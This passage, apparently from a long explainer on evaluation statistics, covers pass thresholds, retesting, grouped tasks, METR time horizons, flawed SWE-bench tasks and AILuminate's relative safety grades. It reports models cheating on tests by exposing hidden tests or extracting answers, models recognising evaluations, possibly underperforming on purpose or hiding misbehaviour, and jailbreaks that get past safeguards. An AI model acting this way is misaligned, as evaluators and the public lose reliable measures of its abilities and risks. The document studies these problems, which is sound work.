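An assistant now needs to score about 83.1%, which means completing 333 of the 400 tasks. The guard band of about 3 points puts the acceptance threshold above the assistant's true success rate, so the assistant passes only about 28% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a true rate of about 85.4%.

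With 4,000 tasks, the standard error falls to 0.6 points and the required score falls to about 81.0%, so the same assistant passes about 95% of the time. An assistant that fails the smaller test may therefore still be above 80%, but the evaluators haven't shown that it is.

The same figures apply to a test meant to rule out a dangerous capability. If a model must succeed on fewer than 20% of hazardous tasks and its true success rate is 18%, a 400-task test will rule out the capability with 95% confidence only about 28% of the time.

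Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, warn that the usual error bars are far too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. For a perfect score on 20 tasks, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, yet a model with a true success rate of 86% would get all 20 right about 5% of the time.

### Taking the test again

A developer whose assistant fails might try again with 400 new tasks. If the chance of passing on each attempt is p, the chance of passing at least once in three attempts is 1 − (1 − p)³. For the 82% assistant, allowing three attempts raises the chance of passing from 28% to about 63%.

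Three attempts also help an assistant whose true rate is exactly 80%. The guard band is meant to limit its chance of passing to 5%, but three attempts raise this to about 14%. (The real figures are nearer 6% and 16%, because the formula is approximate and nobody can complete a fraction of a task.)

Combining the three tests into a single test of 1,200 tasks is a better use of the same work. The 82% assistant then passes about 57% of the time, almost as often as with three separate attempts, while the 80% assistant still passes close to 5% of the time. In a rule-out test, the equivalent abuse is to run the test three times and report only the lowest score.

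These calculations assume new tasks each time, but developers often rerun the same ones. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding models ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software problems. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores varied even at temperature zero, a setting that in theory makes a model give the same answer every time. In one pair of runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (word fragments) and then differed slightly in phrasing. One run then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched more widely and solved the task.

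One of these models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 34.4% in one set-up, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. For 500 independent tasks, Miller's formula gives a total standard error of 2.1 points. Since variances add, about half of the variance comes from differences between runs and half from the choice of tasks. Averaging many runs on the same 500 tasks removes only the first half.

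*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the noise due to the choice of questions from the noise due to variation in a model's answers, across many tests. When two models answer the same questions, the variation in their answers usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does. Averaging repeated runs is therefore more useful for comparing models than for deciding whether one model's true success rate is above a fixed threshold.

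### Tasks that share a source

Test tasks are often not independent. SWE-bench Verified takes all its tasks from 12 software projects, and some mathematics tests include many versions of the same problem with different names and numbers. A model that solves one version can probably solve the others, so ten versions provide much less information than ten unrelated problems.

GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems built from templates. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) found that the score on 100 of these problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. In the second case, a 95% confidence interval that ignored the templates contained the true score only 51% of the time.

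A standard formula from survey research says that grouping multiplies the standard error by about

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of tasks from each source. The value ρ measures how alike those tasks are, from 0 for unrelated tasks to 1 for tasks that a model either all passes or all fails. Qiu estimated ρ at about 0.04 for software projects and 0.74 for mathematics templates.

Suppose the 400 tasks in the pass-mark example come in 40 groups of ten, but the evaluators treat them as independent and keep the required score at 83.1%.

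| Tasks | ρ | Standard error at a true rate of 80% | Chance that an 80% assistant passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 2.0 points | 6% |
| Grouped, as alike as tasks from one software project | 0.037 | 2.3 points | 9% |
| Grouped, as alike as versions of one template | 0.74 | 5.5 points | 29% |

Grouping can make the guard band too narrow without changing the number of tasks or the published error bar. Miller found a similar problem in a reading test with several questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated the usual way.

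Evaluators can estimate ρ before they run a test. In Qiu's experiment, data from 15 other mathematics questions predicted that using ten templates would make the spread 3.49 times as large, and the measured figure was 3.52. For SWE-bench Verified, public results from ten earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one. Estimating the effect from the test's own results works badly when the test has only a few sources, because such a test can't measure the differences between sources.

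### Eleven hours or more than 270

A test with independent tasks and a correct error bar can still give a badly wrong result if the evaluators can't agree on what counts as a success. METR had this problem when it measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

METR reports a model's ability as its 50% time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that it should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals to complete software tasks, runs the model six times on each task, and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. One way to write the curve is

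P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

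| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these figures a robust measurement. It also regards values above 16 hours as unreliable, because its tasks aren't long enough. More runs would narrow each interval but wouldn't show which row to use.

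A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so counting the attempt as a success probably overstates its ability. Counting it as a failure may understate its ability, because the model might have solved the task without cheating. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the second interval is so wide. The right choice also depends on the capability being tested, because breaking into the scoring system is evidence of skill in a test of hacking ability.

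The choice would matter under the proposal that OpenAI stop when a model's time horizon reaches two months, or about 350 hours of full-time work. The first interval is far below this threshold, the second includes it, and the third result could be on either side.

METR drew its conclusion from other test scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend, not from the measurement. It did not think that the model was far ahead of its rivals or met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, and this judgement was reasonable.

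Other models besides GPT-5.6 Sol also cheat. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, built CheatBench to measure how often models take forbidden shortcuts. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 78% for Grok, 75% for Gemini and 11% for Claude Opus 5.5. Comparing time horizons is therefore risky even when evaluators apply the same rule on cheating to every model, because the rule affects some scores much more than others.

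The curve used to estimate time horizons adds another uncertainty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refitted METR's data without assuming that tasks get harder for AI at a steady rate as the time humans need increases. Difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A developer that sets its margin as a multiple of the time horizon can't assume that the same multiple always gives the same protection.

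METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models design new AI evaluations and METR's staff judge whether the evaluations are useful. Longer tasks should make large time horizons easier to measure, but human judgement introduces its own errors. In the full title of METR's account of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

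### Tests that fail correct answers

SWE-bench Verified checks a model's code by running automated tests on it. The model sees a description of the problem and the existing code, but not the tests. If the tests require something the description leaves out, a correct solution can fail.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4% of the tasks had flaws in the tests or description that made them extremely difficult or impossible even for a very capable person or model.

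Most of the flawed tasks had tests that were too narrow. One required a specific function name that the description never mentioned. Others had tests that were too wide, such as a task whose description covered one bug while its tests checked fixes for three.

The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks that OpenAI selected. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full 500. If nobody could pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%.

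With an 80% pass mark, these flaws could cause a better model to fail and a worse one to pass. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones scores 79.4% and fails. One that solves 89% of the sound tasks, but also reproduces the expected answers to 31 flawed ones from its training data, scores 80.6% and passes.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a recollection that the parameter had been added in about that version of the software. OpenAI then probed models from three companies, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, so their training data had evidently included part of the test.

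OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that top scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. AI agents reviewed the tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken (27.4%). Five engineers separately reviewed each suspect task and counted 249 as broken (34.1%).

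"Broken" covers more than "flawed" did in the first audit. It includes strict tests, incomplete descriptions and misleading descriptions, which all tend to make good solutions fail. It also includes tests that check too little and so pass incomplete solutions. The engineers chose this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%.

About 23% to 25% of the benchmark's tasks had faults that tend to make correct solutions fail, not counting tasks with lenient tests. If those faults always made correct solutions fail, the highest possible score would be about 75% to 77%, but the best model had scored 80.3%. It must have passed at least 26 tasks whose faults should have made an honest, correct solution fail.

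A model that scores above the apparent maximum may have remembered the answers, guessed what the hidden tests wanted, or copied solutions, or the auditors may have called some tasks broken when they were only hard. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models took solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Evaluators can't tell from the score which explanation is right, so they have to read what the model did.

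### Getting a model to do its best

A model can also score low because the evaluators failed to draw out what it can do, a problem called *under-elicitation*. An important cause is the *scaffold*, the program that gives a model its tools and manages its steps.

Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral-2, a coding model, with two scaffolds. It solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified with one and 34.9% with the other. The difference, almost 29 points, is about 19 times the larger of the two standard deviations between runs. If a rule-out test had a threshold of 50%, the choice of scaffold would decide the result. Ten identical runs with the weaker scaffold would consistently place the model below the threshold, which would be wrong because it can score above 50% with the other scaffold.

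Evaluators can also weaken a model by lowering its sampling temperature to reduce noise. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature but only 20.4% at zero, where its scores varied just as much. Miller advises against lowering the temperature for this purpose.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets at each task and how many must succeed. With one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try, 52.9% at least once in five tries, and 15.5% on all five. The 15.5% figure is the most relevant to an employer who wants dependable work. A rule-out test based on single attempts can greatly understate the danger from an attacker who can try repeatedly and recognise a success, since that attacker gets the 52.9% rate.

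METR tries to limit under-elicitation by choosing and adjusting the scaffold on a small, separate set of tasks before the main test. It also checks that the model had enough tokens to finish. These precautions help, but nobody can prove that a better scaffold doesn't exist.

### Errors that pass a dangerous model

An error that lowers a test score can cause false rejection of a coding assistant that must score above a pass mark, but false acceptance of a model that must score below a danger threshold.

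| Source of error | Usual effect on the score | When a model must score high | When a model must score low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests fail correct answers | Too low | False rejection | False acceptance |
| Tests pass incomplete answers | Too high | False acceptance | False rejection |
| Model saw the answers in training | Too high | False acceptance | False rejection |
| Evaluators count cheating as success | Too high | False acceptance | False rejection |
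| Evaluators count cheating as failure | Sometimes too low | False rejection | False acceptance |
| Weak scaffold or too few attempts | Too low | False rejection | False acceptance |
| Model underperforms on purpose | Too low | False rejection | False acceptance |

Chance, including the extra scatter from grouped tasks, can wrongly place a score above or below the threshold. The other errors usually shift scores in one direction, like the bias in a reactor's trip channel, and evaluators can't assume they cancel out.

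OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified both to advertise coding ability and to track capabilities covered by its Preparedness Framework. If the benchmark's tests reject correct code, OpenAI loses some publicity, but the lower score could also make a model look safer than it is.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can deliberately underperform only if it can tell that it is being tested. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that models know they are being monitored and that training can inadvertently teach them to avoid detection.

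A model that recognises a test may still perform as well as it can, so recognition doesn't prove that its score is wrong. Evaluators can't measure how recognition affects the score by adding more tasks, because the model may recognise those too. In a test of behaviour, the likely error is passing a model that should fail, which was the worry about Claude Mythos 5.2's sandbox results.

GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassured METR. The model cheated openly enough for people to notice, and OpenAI had avoided training it to keep signs of bad intent out of its written reasoning, so METR expected that more serious problems, such as systematic attempts to gain power, would also have been visible. METR said it might become more worried if a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because that model could have learned to hide them. METR thinks ordinary testing before release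 can't settle whether a model is hiding misbehaviour, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

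## AILuminate and safety grades set by typical models

For most kinds of harm, nobody knows how many unsafe answers from a chatbot are too many, and even perfect measurement of its behaviour would not settle this. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that builds AI benchmarks, avoids the question in its safety benchmark, AILuminate, by comparing each chatbot with two small models that anyone can download. A chatbot that gives roughly as many unsafe answers as these models receives a grade of "Good".

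### Prompts and graders

Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe version 1.0 of the benchmark. MLCommons sends a chatbot 12,000 prompts that try to draw out an unacceptable answer, 1,000 in each of 12 hazard categories:

- *Physical hazards* are violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- *Non-physical hazards* are non-violent crimes, hate, defamation, privacy and intellectual property.
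- *Contextual hazards*, which matter only in some settings, are sexual content and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law.

Each prompt gets one answer, with no follow-up. Some prompts are direct requests, and others use a simple pretext, such as a user claiming to be an AI safety researcher. None imitates an expert who adapts to the chatbot's answers. In a side study for the benchmark, the company PRISM Eval adapted its prompts, and their success rate rose from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

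MLCommons keeps the 12,000 official prompts secret so that developers can't train on them. Developers can practise on another 12,000 from the same pool, and MLCommons holds further prompts in reserve.

Several language models then judge whether each answer violates the benchmark's standard. To tune these graders, MLCommons had three people label each answer in a sample and used the majority label. It doesn't reveal which models it uses or how it combines their results, because a developer could put the same graders inside a chatbot and block every answer they would flag.

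The grading doesn't account for severity. Medical advice without a disclaimer counts as much against a model as instructions for making nerve gas, and medical advice with a disclaimer passes even if it is wrong.

### The grade boundaries

A system's score is the percentage of its answers that the graders mark as violations. Most grades depend on the ratio of this score to the reference score. The last column uses an invented reference score of 2%.

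| Grade | Boundary in version 1.0 | With a 2% reference |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Score of 0.1% or less | 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times the reference | Up to 1% |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times | Between 1% and 3% |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times | From 3% to just under 6% |
| Poor | 3 times or more | 6% or more |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, which have fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights, and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. At least two accessible systems therefore always earn Good or better. Excellent is the only grade with a fixed threshold.

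The 2024 trial version also compared systems with accessible ones, but gave its grades harsher names. In MLCommons' *Benchmark for general purpose AI chat model*, a system similar to the best accessible ones was rated "Moderate Risk", while version 1.0 calls roughly the same middle position "Good". A system with at least four times the risk of the best accessible ones was rated "High Risk".

In February 2025, MLCommons (2025) added French in version 1.1 without changing the boundaries, which it still lists for its current benchmarks. It has also drafted a test of *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, which measures how much worse a system becomes under attack. This change does not measure how safe a system is overall, since a system that goes from 30% unsafe answers to 33% deteriorates less than one that goes from 1% to 10%, but is far less safe.

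### A system just inside Good

Suppose a chatbot's true rate of unsafe answers is 2.9% and the reference is 2%, so the Good grade ends at 3%. With 12,000 independent prompts, the standard error is √(0.029 × 0.971 / 12,000), or 0.15 percentage points. The boundary is about two-thirds of a standard error away, so sampling variation alone would give the chatbot a Fair grade about 26% of the time.

The boundary is uncertain too, because MLCommons has to measure the reference systems. A 2% score on 12,000 prompts has a standard error of 0.13 points, so a boundary at 1.5 times that score has a standard error of 0.19 points. If the errors in the boundary and the chatbot's score are independent, the chance that the chatbot is graded Fair rises to about 34%. Using the same prompts for both systems probably lowers this chance somewhat. An error in the reference score also shifts the boundary for every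 system. If the reference scored 1.9%, Good would end at 2.85%, and the chatbot would be graded Fair more often than not.

Each hazard's grade is based on only 1,000 prompts. At the same rates, the chatbot would be graded Fair on a given hazard more than 40% of the time.

Real reference scores are much higher than 2%. In MLCommons' *English (US) official benchmark for general purpose AI chat model (V1.0)*, the Good grade for indiscriminate weapons runs from 12.2% to 36.6%, which implies a reference score of 24.4%. The lowest reference score is about 11%, for hate. Near the upper boundary for weapons, the standard error is about 1.5 points, while the Good grade spans 24 points, so sampling error can change the grades of only a few systems close to a boundary.

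### Errors by the graders

Ghosh and colleagues regard mistakes by the graders as the largest source of error they have observed, but they don't state an error rate. They built the graders to miss as few violations as possible and accepted a high rate of false alarms in return.

They argue that this bias has much less effect on the grades because the reference score contains it too. That is only partly right. If t is a system's true rate of unsafe answers, m the share of violations that the graders miss and u the share of acceptable answers that they wrongly flag, then

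measured score = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)u

Missed violations lower every score by the same factor, so the effect cancels when MLCommons divides one score by another. False alarms add nearly the same amount to every score, which pulls the ratios towards 1. The table uses invented error rates, with graders missing 10% of violations and wrongly flagging 2% of acceptable answers.

| True rate | Grade with perfect graders | Measured score | Ratio to reference | Grade received |
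|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 2.0% | 0.53 | Good |
| 2% (reference) | Good | 3.8% | 1 | Good |
| 2.9% | Good | 4.6% | 1.21 | Good |
| 4% | Fair | 5.5% | 1.47 | Good |
| 6% | Poor | 7.3% | 1.94 | Fair |

The system at 2.9% is now safely inside Good, but so is one with twice the reference's true rate, and a perfect system gets the same grade.

The distortion is smaller when the reference score is around 20%, because two points of false alarms are a small part of that score. It will grow if models improve and the graders don't. An Excellent grade would be almost impossible to earn unless the graders wrongly flagged fewer than one acceptable answer in 1,000.

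MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* gives a second defence, that the test has enough prompts to limit the effect of false judgements. More prompts reduce the effect of random mistakes but not of a steady bias. Such a bias can also differ between systems, for instance if the graders more often fail to recognise one chatbot's style of refusal. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the error band around a score can span several grades.

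MLCommons' *Continuous Prompt Stewardship* (2026) cites Messing's (2026) finding that disagreement between graders over individual items accounts for 44–61% of the variance in safety measurements. MLCommons plans to have qualified people judge the answers that its graders find difficult, because ambiguous prompts often test the most important boundaries.

### Published grades

MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 English-language systems, all from 2024. MLCommons has also published three French results and anonymised results from a Chinese trial.

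| Language | Excellent | Very Good | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| French | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chinese (trial) | 0 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Twenty of the 33 results are Good, and five are worse than Good. The one Poor grade went to OLMo, a research model that MLCommons included as a control partly because it was older and less tuned for safety. The lists give grades rather than scores, so a reader can't tell a system at 0.6 times the reference from one at 1.4 times.

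In English, Mistral Large and the smaller Ministral 8B each got Fair on their own and Good with a filter on their output, which puts the filtered and unfiltered versions on either side of a grade boundary.

The English grades also depend heavily on the choice of reference. Gemma 2 9b, a small open model from Google, got Very Good, so its score was at most half the reference. It must have been the better of the two reference systems, since the worse one's score is the reference. If MLCommons had used Gemma's score instead, the reference would have been at most half as high. The other reference system would have dropped from Good to Fair or Poor, and both systems graded Fair would have become Poor.

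In French, Gemma's grade fell to Good, while the grade for Mistral Large with its filter rose to Very Good. Neither change shows how that system's rate of unsafe answers differs between the languages, because the reference used for grading can differ too.

The grades become lenient when the reference systems do badly, as in the Chinese trial. In MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a system can give unacceptable answers to up to 89.5% of the indiscriminate weapons prompts and still be graded Good, which implies a reference score of about 60%. For nine of the 12 hazards, no system can be graded Poor, because three times the reference score is more than 100%.

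### Arguments for and against a relative scale

A relative scale gives developers a target they know is attainable, because a small public model has already reached it. It also lets buyers compare systems tested on the same prompts. The standard rises as the reference systems improve. Peter Mattson, one of the project's chairs, described the grades as "something that a nonexpert can actually understand and reason with", according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024).

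To set an absolute limit, MLCommons would need to know how much harm a given rate of unsafe answers causes, and it doesn't. Contractors supplied its prompts, and according to an early risk checklist for version 1.0, MLCommons had adopted none of the three listed remedies for a test that fails to match real use. An 18% violation rate on these prompts therefore doesn't mean that 18% of real users with harmful aims would succeed.

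The main objection is that a typical system can pass no matter how unsafe typical systems are. The method guarantees a grade of Good only to the two reference systems, and Mistral Large failed to reach it in English without a filter, but 12 of the 15 English systems did. Matching current combat helmets was easier to justify, because those helmets stopped almost every test bullet, whereas by the graders' count the English reference systems violated the standard on roughly one in four weapons prompts.

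MLCommons's question-and-answer page describes the Good grade inconsistently, as a "competitive" level of safety in one place and the "minimum acceptable" level in another. The ratio supports the first description, but nothing in the calculation supports the second, which is a judgement about acceptable harm. Elsewhere, MLCommons warns that Good means that a system's risk is similar to or lower than the reference's, "not that it is risk free".

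The overall grade can also hide a serious weakness. With a 2% reference, a system could give 120 unsafe answers, all about weapons, and still get Very Good overall. Its weapons grade would be Poor if the reference for that hazard were also 2%, so a buyer needs to read both grades.

### Changing the reference

If better small models lower the reference from 2% to 1%, a chatbot with a score of 2.5% drops from Good to Fair even though its answers haven't changed. The new grade is useful for choosing between today's systems, but it is misleading to someone checking whether one system has deteriorated, who also needs the score.

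If the prompts and graders stay the same, adding a new accessible system can lower the overall reference but not raise it. The references for single hazards can move either way. For example, a new system that is better overall but worse on weapons could replace one of the two reference systems and loosen the weapons boundary for all systems.

If models become very safe, the scale will also lose its Very Good grade. Once the reference falls to 0.2%, half of it equals the fixed threshold for Excellent, which leaves no range for Very Good.

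MLCommons ties each official score to a version of the benchmark. Under its advertising rules, a company that states its grade must name the system, the language, the version and the date it looked up the result. Companies must also label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete.

Changing the prompts can alter grades too. MLCommons plans to replace prompts when they no longer separate good systems from bad ones, for example because nearly every system handles them safely. Dropping easy prompts makes the test harder, so MLCommons would need to run the reference systems again on the new prompts. Open weights make this possible years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a model it offers only through its own servers. If MLCommons graded each system against both the old and the new reference for one release, readers could see how much of a change in grade came from the reference.

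BenchRisk, which assesses benchmarks against 57 ways they can fail, gave AILuminate 75 out of 100 for longevity, compared with a median of 5 for the 26 benchmarks reviewed. MLCommons calls BenchRisk independent, but it has close ties to AILuminate. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) names MLCommons' trial benchmark as its inspiration, and MLCommons' *Resources* reports that members of the AILuminate working group helped to develop BenchRisk's forerunner. The high longevity score is evidence that the hidden and reserve prompts will keep the test useful for longer, but not that 1.5 times the reference is the right upper limit for a Good grade.

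## Choosing a margin when typical performance is near the threshold

AILuminate's designers deliberately set the middle of the Good grade at the level of existing models. More often, people learn that typical performance is close to a threshold when sound units start to fail. They then have to decide whether to change the units, the test or the threshold.

### The cases side by side

| Case | What the threshold rested on | Typical performance | What failed | What people changed |
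|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valves | A manufacturing standard for new valves | Ordinary drift often exceeded 1% | Many valves by a little, some with stuck discs by a lot | Plants won a 3% tolerance but still reset valves to 1% |
| Steam isolation valves | An estimate of radiation dose | 58% of tests passed, 25% leaked over eight times the limit | Mostly gross failures, at a few plants | Owners improved maintenance, and Limerick later won a higher limit |
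| Reactor trip channels | Calculated instrument errors | Close enough for normal drift to matter | Channels whose setpoints drifted | Plants adopted separate as-found and as-left bands |
| Airliner structures | Custom, at 1.5 times limit load | Just above the threshold, to save weight | The A380 at 97% of ultimate load, the 777X at 99% | Airbus reinforced the wing, and the factor stayed |
| Combat helmets | A standard borrowed from body armour | 0.06% of shots penetrated, against a 10% standard | Almost nothing | The Army added a strict first stage |
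| AI capability thresholds | Judgements about dangerous abilities | Closer with each release | The companies' ability to rule a capability out | Companies added safeguards when in doubt and rewrote thresholds |
| AILuminate | The scores of two small open models | Mostly "Good" | Five of 33 results were below "Good" | MLCommons kept the boundaries |

Both kinds of valve failed often but needed different remedies. A wider tolerance suited the many relief valves that failed by a small margin, but owners had to repair the isolation valves before it made sense to consider a higher limit.

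A threshold with a weak basis isn't necessarily wrong, as airliners' long record with a safety factor of 1.5 suggests. A calculated threshold can also leave room for a change, as it did at Limerick.

The comparison is weakest between valves and AI models. A reactor has several valves of similar design, each with its own test history, so engineers can estimate an average and a spread and judge whether one bad reading is unusual. An AI developer has one model, and every copy has the same weaknesses. The spread in its scores comes from the choice of tasks, random differences between runs and how evaluators set up the model. When the developer releases a new model, much of what the developer knew about the previous model's margin is out of date.

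Unlike a valve, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and change its behavior, so further tests may only repeat the same wrong result.

### Diagnosing the failures

The first step is to record every result as a number, including the passes. The average and spread of the results then give an estimate of the failure rate, though a rough one if the sample is small. With 20 readings, the standard deviation is uncertain by about 16%. If the average appears to be two standard deviations from the threshold, the estimated failure rate is 2.3%, but the true rate could easily be 0.9% or 4.3%.

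Measuring the same unit repeatedly shows how much of the spread is measurement error. For an AI model, evaluators can repeat runs, change the scaffold and draw new tasks to see which affects the score most.

The next step is to separate near misses from gross failures. One way is to fit a curve to the bulk of the results and count how many failures it predicts. If the prediction roughly matches the recorded number, as it did for Susquehanna's relief valves, ordinary variation explains nearly all the failures. If there are many more failures than predicted, and they come from one plant or manufacturer, the extra ones probably have a separate cause. Recalculating the pass rate with a much looser threshold also helps. If the rate barely rises, moving the threshold is the wrong remedy.

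Then find out where the threshold came from. Somebody should be able to produce the calculation, or admit that there isn't one.

- If it rests on a safety analysis, engineers can rerun the analysis with current data. Any relaxation uses up some of the margin between the threshold and the safety limit, so they need to know how much is left.
- If it rests on habit, there is no analysis to rerun, and someone has to make the first one. They may discover that other equipment has come to depend on the old value.
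- If it rests on past performance, a failure means that a unit is worse than its predecessors. That is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the unit is dangerous.

### Choosing what to change

| Change | When it fits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the units | There are gross failures, or near misses are cheap to fix | Repairs don't last, or a new design brings new faults |
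| Reduce measurement error | Error makes up much of the spread | The test measures the wrong thing more precisely |
| Re-analyse and move the threshold | Most failures are near misses and the safety limit is far away | Decline takes longer to notice |
| Set the threshold for the whole system | The units share one job | A part with its own limit loses its protection |
| Add an investigation band | A near miss may be an early sign of a fault | Staff learn to explain results away |
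| Test more units | Chance decides too many results | A badly chosen limit lets poor designs pass more often |

Fixing gross failures should come first, because they usually contribute most of the risk and they distort the average and spread used for everything else. Improving the units or the measurements should come next, since either can reduce false rejection and false acceptance at the same time. For the stairwell fan, more consistent manufacturing is better than a better meter if the cost is similar, because it leaves far fewer weak fans that could be wrongly accepted.

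Moving the threshold makes sense when these improvements cost more than the extra strictness is worth. Engineers should then check everything that relied on the old value, as the dispute over relief-valve discharge pipes shows. They can also loosen the as-found limit but keep the as-left limit, so that units still return to service in good condition.

Several of these changes have equivalents in AI. A developer can retrain the model, improve the test, or apply the threshold to the whole system, including the model's safeguards. The last option needs care because safeguards may share a weakness. If one phrasing of a request gets past both the model's training and the classifier that monitors it, the two layers protect little better than one. Treating an unclear result as a crossing of the threshold works like an investigation band, except that the developer adds safeguards before investigating.

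### Weighing the two errors

Someone still has to choose the value, and that depends on how much each kind of mistake costs. The average cost of the mistakes for each unit tested is

expected cost = P(false rejection) × C<sub>R</sub> + P(false acceptance) × C<sub>A</sub>

where C<sub>R</sub> is the cost of rejecting a good unit and C<sub>A</sub> is the cost of accepting a poor one. The best threshold is the one that makes this sum smallest.

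Suppose rejecting a sound fan costs $1,000. As before, fans average 1,000 L/s with a scatter of 16, the meter error is 12, and a fan is weak if its true flow is below 960. The table gives the total cost for 10,000 fans at three thresholds, to the nearest $10,000.

| Threshold | Sound fans rejected | Weak fans accepted | Total if accepting a weak fan costs $1,000 | If it costs $10,000 | If it costs $100,000 |
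|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 937.5 L/s | 3 | 56 | $60,000 | $570,000 | $5,650,000 |
| 957.5 L/s | 132 | 26 | $160,000 | $390,000 | $2,760,000 |
| 972.5 L/s | 789 | 5 | $790,000 | $840,000 | $1,310,000 |

Each threshold is the best possible one for one of the three costs. To see why, let p be the chance that a fan is weak, given its reading. Passing the fan costs p × C<sub>A</sub> on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × C<sub>R</sub>. The inspector should therefore reject it when

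p > C<sub>R</sub> / (C<sub>R</sub> + C<sub>A</sub>)

Rejecting a fan is the better choice when the chance that it is weak exceeds 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 9% if false acceptance is ten times as bad as false rejection, and 1% if it is 100 times as bad. For a reading r, the best estimate of the true flow is 1,000 + 0.64(r − 1,000) L/s, with a standard deviation of 9.6 L/s. The 0.64 is the share of the variance in readings that comes from differences between fans. A reading of 972.5 L/s gives an estimate of 982.4 L/s, which is 2.33 standard deviations above 960 L/s, so the chance that the fan is weak is 1%.

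If false acceptance and false rejection are equally bad, the best threshold is 22.5 L/s below the requirement of 960 L/s. This is because so few fans are weak that a reading of 950 L/s more often comes from a sound fan and a low meter reading than from a weak fan. As false acceptance becomes worse relative to false rejection, the best threshold rises above 960 L/s, which creates a guard band.

A tenfold change in the cost of false acceptance moves the best threshold by only 15 to 20 L/s, so a rough estimate of the costs is enough to choose a sensible threshold. Reducing measurement error saves more than fine-tuning the threshold. If the inspector halves the meter error and lowers the threshold to about 969 L/s, the total cost in the most expensive case falls from $1,310,000 to about $425,000.

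The calculation treats a fan at 959 L/s as being as bad as one at 700 L/s, although only the second would let smoke reach the stairs. A more realistic version makes the loss depend on the fan's true flow. It also has to include worn and broken fans, which the bell curve leaves out. For an AI model, p has to come from judgement because there is no population of similar models to count.

The maker often bears the loss from rejecting good units, while the public bears much of the harm from accepting bad ones. A maker that minimises only its own losses will therefore choose a threshold that is too lenient, even if it calculates those losses correctly.

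### Vaughan and the Challenger O-rings

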